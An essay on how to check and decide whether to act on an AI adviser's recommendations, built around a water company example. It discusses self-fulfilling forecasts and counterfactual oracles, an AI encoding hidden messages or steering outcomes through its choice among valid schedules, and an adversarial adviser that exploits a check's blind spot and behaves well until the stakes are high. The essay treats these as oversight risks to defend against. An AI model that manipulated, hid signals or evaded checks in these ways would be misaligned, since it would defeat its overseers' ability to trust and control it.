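A forecast can pass the most obvious check, which is to wait and see whether it comes true, and still have caused the harm it predicted. Suppose a town's water company can supply 120 megalitres a day and the town normally uses 100. If the AI forecasts no shortage, people use water as usual and there is none. If it forecasts a shortage and the company publishes the forecast, households fill their baths and buckets, demand rises to 130 megalitres, and there is a shortage.

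*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an AI with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. If a harmful forecast and a harmless one would each come true once given, a reward for accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the harmless one. People who ask about risks usually want a warning that leads somebody to prevent what it predicts.

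Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle deals with this well. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating people. In the example, it has to forecast demand in a town that never hears the forecast, so its answer is 100 megalitres.

The oracle can still give useful warnings. If a main is going to burst in August unless somebody repairs it, the oracle predicts the burst, the company repairs the main, and the forecast turns out to be wrong. The error doesn't reduce the oracle's reward, because it is not rewarded for answers that people read.

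When the answer stays hidden, though, nobody gets the warning. If the company hides one answer in a hundred, it will sooner or later hide one that it badly needed. Asking a second oracle the same question doesn't solve this, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. The first oracle might expect this, and would then be forecasting a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to hide anything. But that requires control over how the AI plans, which an overseer who judges only its outputs doesn't have.

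The design removes the AI's incentive to manipulate people, but its answers can still cause harm. An honest forecast of 118 megalitres might alarm enough households to cause a shortage. When an answer could affect the outcome, the overseer should consider who will read it, or ask a different question. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone announces it. "Will it rain tomorrow?" is such a question, but "Which company's shares will rise most next week?" may not be, because investors might buy the shares the AI names.

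### Sound answers that add up to harm

Suppose the AI advises two teams at the water company. It tells one to empty the north tank for cleaning on Tuesday, which is safe because the south tank can supply the town. It tells the other to close the pipe from the south tank for repairs on Tuesday, which is safe because the north tank can supply the town. Each recommendation passes its own check, but if both teams follow the advice, the town has no water.

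The company can prevent this by checking each new recommendation together with everything it has already agreed to do. For 50 recommendations, that takes 50 checks. Checking them in pairs would take 1,225 and would still miss cases in which three together cause the harm. But somebody has to keep a complete list, including other departments' decisions. No company has such a list for a whole region, which is why the rise in night-time electricity prices would be hard to catch.

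An adviser that cares about what happens over many answers might also create such a combination on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want an oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer. If they use two oracles, they want to settle the first one's reward before they start the second, so that neither gains by making the other's task easier. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a safe predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses an early answer to make later ones easier. Nobody can confirm from the outputs alone that an AI works like this, so the company still needs its list.

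An AI can serve its own ends even when it gives a single correct answer, if it had several to choose from. Suppose 1,024 schedules meet the specification at the same cost. The AI can then decide anything the specification leaves open, such as which pump wears out first and which supplier gets the order for its replacement. Its choice among 1,024 schedules also carries ten bits of information, so a year of weekly schedules carries 520 bits, enough for a 65-character message. The cautious operators in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example would allow only five bits.

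A Sudoku with only one solution gives an adviser no such freedom. The engineer can limit the AI's freedom by writing tie-breaking rules in advance. For example, she might choose the cheapest schedule, break ties by the fewest pump starts, and break any remaining ties by numerical order. But to confirm that the AI followed the rules, she would have to rule out every other schedule, which may be impractical. She could instead collect passing schedules from several unrelated sources and draw one at random, which reduces each adviser's influence without removing it.

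### Whether an output that matters can be checked

The harms so far depend on a gap in the check that somebody could, at least in principle, have closed. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that for the most important outputs of a very capable AI, people couldn't close the gap. He is concerned with *pivotal* acts, which would stop anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the specialised chips on which AI runs, though he doesn't recommend it. His argument goes roughly like this:

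1. A more capable AI considers options that people don't, so they can't foresee all its options.
2. Its output has to pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before it has its effects.
3. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, the AI's plan for one must use facts about the world that they don't know.
4. People therefore can't work out all the results of the plan from their own knowledge.

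He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could make safe to use by checking it. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know.

The first premise is plausible but matters little, because a checker has to examine only the option that the AI recommends. The third premise is weaker than it looks. People can't factor the product of two 1000-digit primes, but if an AI did, they could easily check its answer. That answer is the result of a calculation, though, and Yudkowsky is thinking of plans that depend on unknown facts about biology or the human mind.

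Paul Christiano says the claim that people couldn't check such outputs is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practice people find it much easier to judge research and technology than to produce them. The air conditioner example partly supports this view, since the medieval owner couldn't explain the machine but could switch it on and feel the cold air.

That trial would show only the effects someone thought to look for. From the 1930s, many refrigerators and air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed safe because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. The machines had worked as promised for decades before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

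Christiano also considers an adviser that is trying to deceive people. He grants that someone could design computer hardware that experts would wrongly think is useful, but expects this to be much harder than designing useful hardware. He also thinks it would be easier to recognise a good argument that the hardware was useless than to design it. This seems right when the only question is whether the hardware works, because people can run it and see. Yudkowsky is worried about something closer to hardware that works perfectly and also does something else.

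The fourth premise is very demanding, since nobody knows all the effects of a new bridge or vaccine either. An overseer needs to rule out the intolerable effects, and can sometimes do so without understanding everything else. For example, if a mechanical valve limits the pressure in the old main, the engineer can tell that a strange schedule won't burst that main without knowing why the AI chose it. But this works only for dangers that she has thought of and can block. A plan to release engineered microbes or reorganise the economy could lead to disaster in too many ways for anyone to list.

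Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of outputs that are both valuable and checkable. A proof assistant can confirm an AI's proof of a theorem that no person could prove, and the theorem might then help people design safer aircraft or more secure software.

Yudkowsky could accept all this, because his claim is about pivotal outputs, and a theorem about fluids wouldn't stop anybody from building a dangerous AI. Proofs don't refute him, but they show that his argument doesn't cover everything worth asking an AI for. A proof that some design for a powerful AI was safe might be pivotal, but nobody knows how to state the theorem.

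His conclusion also matters less if the world doesn't need a single decisive act, or "pivotal act", an idea Christiano dislikes. Although sound recommendations can add up to harm, checked ones might also add up to something very valuable, such as software with far fewer security holes and research that makes the next generation of AI easier to control. Verified programs are especially suitable for this because people can also verify that the parts work together.

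This would take time, and Yudkowsky doubts there would be enough. He expects that two years after the first developer has an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one too.

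## Deciding whether to act

An overseer who has checked a recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. Even a good check misses some harmful recommendations, so she has to weigh the benefit of following a sound one against the damage a harmful one would do.

Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 schedules to a company, and 10 of them are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful schedules and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, so one harmful schedule and about 940 sound ones pass. If each sound schedule saves £1,000, following every schedule that passes benefits the company only if the harmful one costs less than about £940,000. Without the check, the company would follow all 10 harmful schedules and 990 sound ones, so it would benefit only if each harmful one cost less than £99,000.

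In general, let *h* be the share of recommendations that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful ones that the check misses and *r* the share of sound ones that it rejects. Acting on a pass pays if

cost of a harmful one ÷ gain from a sound one < (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*) / (*hm*).

Doubling the false rejections to 10% lowers the limit only from 940 to 891, but doubling the misses to 20% halves it.

These figures are averages, and a company can't rely on later savings to make up for a disaster that bankrupts it. The chance that at least one of the ten harmful recommendations gets through is about 65%.

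### Whether a second check helps

If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 90% of what the first missed. That leaves 0.1 harmful recommendations on average. If it has the same blind spot, it leaves 1, as before. The table assumes that the two checks' false rejections are independent in both cases:

| Checks | Harmful ones that pass | Sound ones that pass | Acting pays if a harmful one costs less than |
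|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 99 times the gain |
| One | 1 | 940 | 940 times |
| Two, independent | 0.1 | 893 | 8,900 times |
| Two, same blind spot | 1 | 893 | 893 times |

A second check that misses the same errors as the first is slightly worse than no second check, because it rejects another 47 sound recommendations and catches no additional errors.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes, and the engineer can measure where. Suppose she plants 200 faults and each check misses 20 of them. If the checks were independent, only about two faults would get past both. If both miss the same 15, the second check catches only a quarter of the faults the first one misses. She might do better with a cruder second check that catches half of all faults, as long as it misses different ones.

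Checks that rely on the same information tend to miss the same errors. Two engineers using the same list of limits will both miss a limit that isn't on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common example in software. Developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code, so the AI often writes both. If it has misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so somebody has to check the tests as well as the code.

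### Where the rates could come from

The engineer can estimate the false rejection rate by running her check on old schedules that worked. To estimate how many recommendations are harmful, she can thoroughly investigate a random sample of past ones, though she will find only the harms that have appeared by then.

The share of harmful recommendations that the check misses is harder to measure, because harmful ones are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items have a defect, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A tester can deliberately include 40 defective items, so that one miss changes the rate by only 2.5 points, but then has to reweight the results to match the actual share of defective items.

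Such a test may also overstate how well human reviewers perform in ordinary work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), an analysis of how institutions can keep up with AI output, notes that people check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults when a third of the items are faulty may catch far fewer when one in a hundred is. Airports address this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that screeners check during ordinary work, and a company could plant faults in the items its reviewers check in the same way.

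All these estimates are least reliable for an adversarial adviser. Suppose the check always catches nine kinds of fault and never catches a tenth kind. If the testers plant all ten kinds equally often, they will measure a detection rate of 90%. An adviser that knows which kind the check misses will use only that kind, and all 10 of its harmful recommendations will pass. The limit then drops to 94 times the gain, which is lower than with no check at all. The adviser's past record doesn't make the estimates more reliable, since it can give sound advice until the stakes are high enough.

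The engineer can also work out how many harmful recommendations her check could miss before acting stopped being worthwhile. If a harmful recommendation would do 500 times as much harm as a sound one does good, acting is worthwhile as long as the check misses fewer than about 19% of harmful ones. She may be confident that her check meets that threshold for honest mistakes, even without knowing the exact rate. She can't be confident of that against an adversary, so it makes more sense to limit the damage any one recommendation can do.

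### What raises or lowers the limit

The cost of a harmful recommendation depends partly on how quickly the company can notice the harm and undo it. Suppose a faulty schedule costs £100,000 a day until the company notices and restores the old one. If that takes two days, the harm costs £200,000, well below the £940,000 limit. If it takes twelve days, the harm costs £1.2 million and the company shouldn't act. Better gauges could shorten that time and so change the decision, even if the check doesn't improve. They don't help with harm that nobody can undo, such as liver damage from a drug.

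A limited first trial further reduces the damage a bad recommendation can do. If the company tries the schedule in one of its 20 districts, a fault that stays within that district does about a twentieth of the damage it would do across all of them. The trial also checks the schedule on the real pipes. But it can reveal only harms that appear before it ends and at that scale, so a trial in one district won't show whether using the schedule everywhere would change the price of electricity.

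The company needs to decide in advance what would stop the trial, and to make sure the trial really does stop when that happens. Jarmak distinguishes a review that records a rejection while the system carries on from a gate that prevents the next step. For the pumps, a low-pressure reading should bring back the old schedule without waiting for a manager's approval. Jarmak also recommends widening an AI's authority one kind of action at a time, without counting success at one kind as evidence for another. For example, ten good weeks of pumping schedules are little reason to let the AI set the chlorine dose.

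More checking takes time, which costs money. After one check, about one in 940 of the recommendations that pass is harmful. If the harm would cost £500,000, the expected loss is about £530 per recommendation. A second, independent check would remove about £480 of that, but it would also reject 5% of sound schedules, costing an average of £50 per recommendation. The second check is therefore worth doing only if it costs less than about £430, including the savings the company loses while it waits. Waiting may also be dangerous. If a tank is already draining, the engineer has to compare following the AI's advice with doing nothing.

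Usually, though, the company can refuse. If it keeps last week's schedule, it knows it will lose £1,000. When nobody can estimate how often the check fails or the most damage that could result, refusing seems the right default. This is harder to accept when a patient will die without an untested drug, because the loss from refusing is so much greater.

### How well people judge AI advice

Many checks end with a person who reads the AI's answer and approves it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, but people also ignore advice that is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They compared two procedures:

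- **Advice.** The person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.
- **Independent judgements.** The person and the AI answer separately. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Independent judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, mainly because people given advice rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with it 71% of the time.

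But when the AI was wrong, independent judgements were about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who had been right at first kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. People tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI, even when they judged separately. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

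An overseer worried about a rare, ruinous recommendation cares most about the cases where the AI is wrong, so she shouldn't copy this procedure unchanged. She could still have a person judge independently, but reject the AI's recommendation whenever the person disagrees with it. Berger and colleagues didn't test that rule. It would let fewer harmful recommendations through, but it would also reject many sound ones, because people and the AI disagreed about a third of the time in these datasets.

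Berger and colleagues assembled the tie-breaking procedure from answers people had already given, so nobody had used it in practice. It also needs people who can answer the question themselves. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, the procedure did worse than three of the versions in which the AI explained its advice. An engineer who can't design a better pumping schedule than the AI's is closer to the position of the people judging those reviews than to that of a dermatologist.

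Their comparison also doesn't show whether one person should judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. An experiment by Agudo and colleagues, described in the training page *Judge first, then ask*, tested both orders. Its 150 participants used a simulated AI, which let the experimenters choose when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right. When it was right, people who saw its answer first did better. The best order therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm, and if accepting a wrong recommendation could burst a main, the engineer should judge first. Even if she can't write the whole schedule, she can write down how low she expects each tank to fall.

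If she and the AI then disagree, arguing with it may not help. The same page describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 in 2023. When they challenged its answers, it mostly tried harder to persuade them that it was right. Newer models may behave differently, but checking a gauge or asking a colleague is a better way to settle the disagreement.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

A reviewer's error rate also depends on how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

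By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered about 84% by the end. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

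Suppose human review catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, one change in a hundred is harmful, and the AI reviewers catch nothing. If humans review 89% of changes, acting on every approved change would be worthwhile overall as long as the harm from a harmful change is less than about 475 times the gain from a sound one. If humans review only 68%, that limit would fall to about 246 times. The official measure of success would show that output had doubled but not that the limit had fallen.

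In the company's own data, the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, so the AI reviewers may have been doing useful work. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but engineers wouldn't have reversed a change over a security hole that nobody had found yet. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets.

AI-written code often gets little review in open-source software too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without commenting. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

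Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates the review load by multiplying the number of items by the time each one needs, then compares it with the reviewers' available time. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the shortage by about 2.6 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. His model uses assumed numbers and is about places like patent offices, where anyone can submit something. A water company can limit its load more easily by asking the AI for fewer schedules.

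### Testing whether the reviewers understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining the people who approve AI-written work. It focuses on AI companies, where AI now writes much of the research code. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people have to explain, without an AI's help, how it works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, because nobody can. If they can't explain the work, the company pauses any release that depends on it until they can show they understand it.

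The auditors can detect a widespread problem by checking only a sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A sample this size would probably miss a single harmful change, so audits can't replace checks on each recommendation.

Bodkin and colleagues report that reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code in 2026 than in early 2024, which they take as evidence that people are paying less attention. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. But contributors were also submitting much more code, so the rate would have fallen even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

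Nobody has tried these audits yet. Staff might cram for them, and auditors might be lenient with a company that pays them. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and independent oversight to prevent this. Some cases don't need an audit. An engineer with a valid certificate, for example, has to understand the limits but not the schedule.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment postponed the duties for AI in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties would probably cover an AI that runs a town's pumps as a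 safety component, but perhaps not one that only suggests cheaper schedules.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias seems to be a weak safeguard. In the ten datasets, people couldn't reliably tell right advice from wrong, and a warning about the bias doesn't give them that ability. They also ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, so a general warning might lead them to ignore even more good advice.

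Naito points out that Article 14 also assumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. It doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so a company could give a trained reviewer the power to reject anything and then send her more than she can read. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

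The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until two people have confirmed it separately. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* says that one person can't simply countersign the other's decision. This should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but a wrong match could still mislead both if they start from the AI's answer.

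The duty still has some use, because overseers can't stop a system without the authority to do so. A company could meet it in a way that better fits the evidence by testing its reviewers with planted faults and limiting how much each has to read.

### An invented case from start to finish

In this invented example, an AI advises a water company with 20 districts to change its weekly pumping schedule. It predicts that the new schedule will save £8,000 a week, mostly by filling the tanks at night. It also suggests lowering the chlorine dose, because the water will spend less time in the tanks.

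The engineer first divides the advice into parts. She can calculate the tank levels and the electricity bill. But too little chlorine could make people ill before the laboratory results came back, so she rejects the advice to reduce it and keeps the current dose. Nobody lists the rust that has settled in some of the old iron mains as a risk, because the flow through them has hardly changed in years.

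The AI attaches a certificate to prove that no schedule within the stated limits could cut the cost by more than 2%. A small program confirms that the certificate is valid, but finds that the schedule would let the north tank fall to 38% on Thursday, below the 40% limit. The AI corrects the schedule, and the new version passes. The program doesn't check the demand forecast, so it can't detect that the forecast is out of date.

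Before reading the AI's explanation, the engineer writes down what she expects the schedule to do. The schedule runs pump four at two o'clock on Wednesday morning, which she hadn't expected. The AI's explanation is that a brewery fills its tanks then. She rings the brewery and learns that it stopped doing this in the spring. With a corrected forecast, the saving drops to £6,500. She also gets a critique from another developer's model. Like the AI's output, the critique doesn't mention rust. It contains two objections, and she spends half a day finding out that both are wrong.

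Next, she runs the schedule in a hydraulic model of the pipes and simulates pump failures at different times. The tanks are lowest at eleven at night, just before electricity gets cheap. If the main pump fails then, the hospital loses pressure after 40 minutes, compared with three hours under the old schedule. A repair crew needs 90 minutes to arrive. She raises the minimum level for that tank, which reduces the saving to £6,000. The model also shows water flowing backwards through some of the mains at night. The pressure stays normal and the model doesn't track rust, so the schedule passes.

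The company then starts a two-week trial of the new schedule in one district. The control room will restore the old schedule if the pressure drops below 1.5 bar, a tank falls below 40% or more than five customers complain in a morning. On the third morning, 14 households report brown water. The reversed flow has stirred up the rust. The operator restores the old schedule, and the company spends £15,000 on flushing the mains and handing out bottled water.

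A full two-week trial would have delayed £11,400 of savings in the other 19 districts. If the company had skipped it and all 20 districts had reacted the same way, the cleaning would have cost £300,000. The trial is therefore worth its cost if the chance of such a fault is above about 4%. With the error rates assumed at the start of this section, the chance after a single check would be about 0.1%, too low to justify the trial, but a check's error rate is measured only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and rust wasn't one of them. The engineer had to guess the chance of a fault nobody had listed, and 4% doesn't seem high for pipes that had never carried water this way.

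She adds a rule against reversing the flow in iron mains that a crew hasn't flushed. The AI's next schedule is a new recommendation, so it goes through every check again before a second trial. That trial finishes without being stopped, and the company extends the schedule to five districts and then to all 20.

Two weeks is too short to show whether the extra starts will wear out the pumps, so she books an inspection after six months. She also watches the price of night-time electricity, which could rise if the neighbouring companies have had the same advice.
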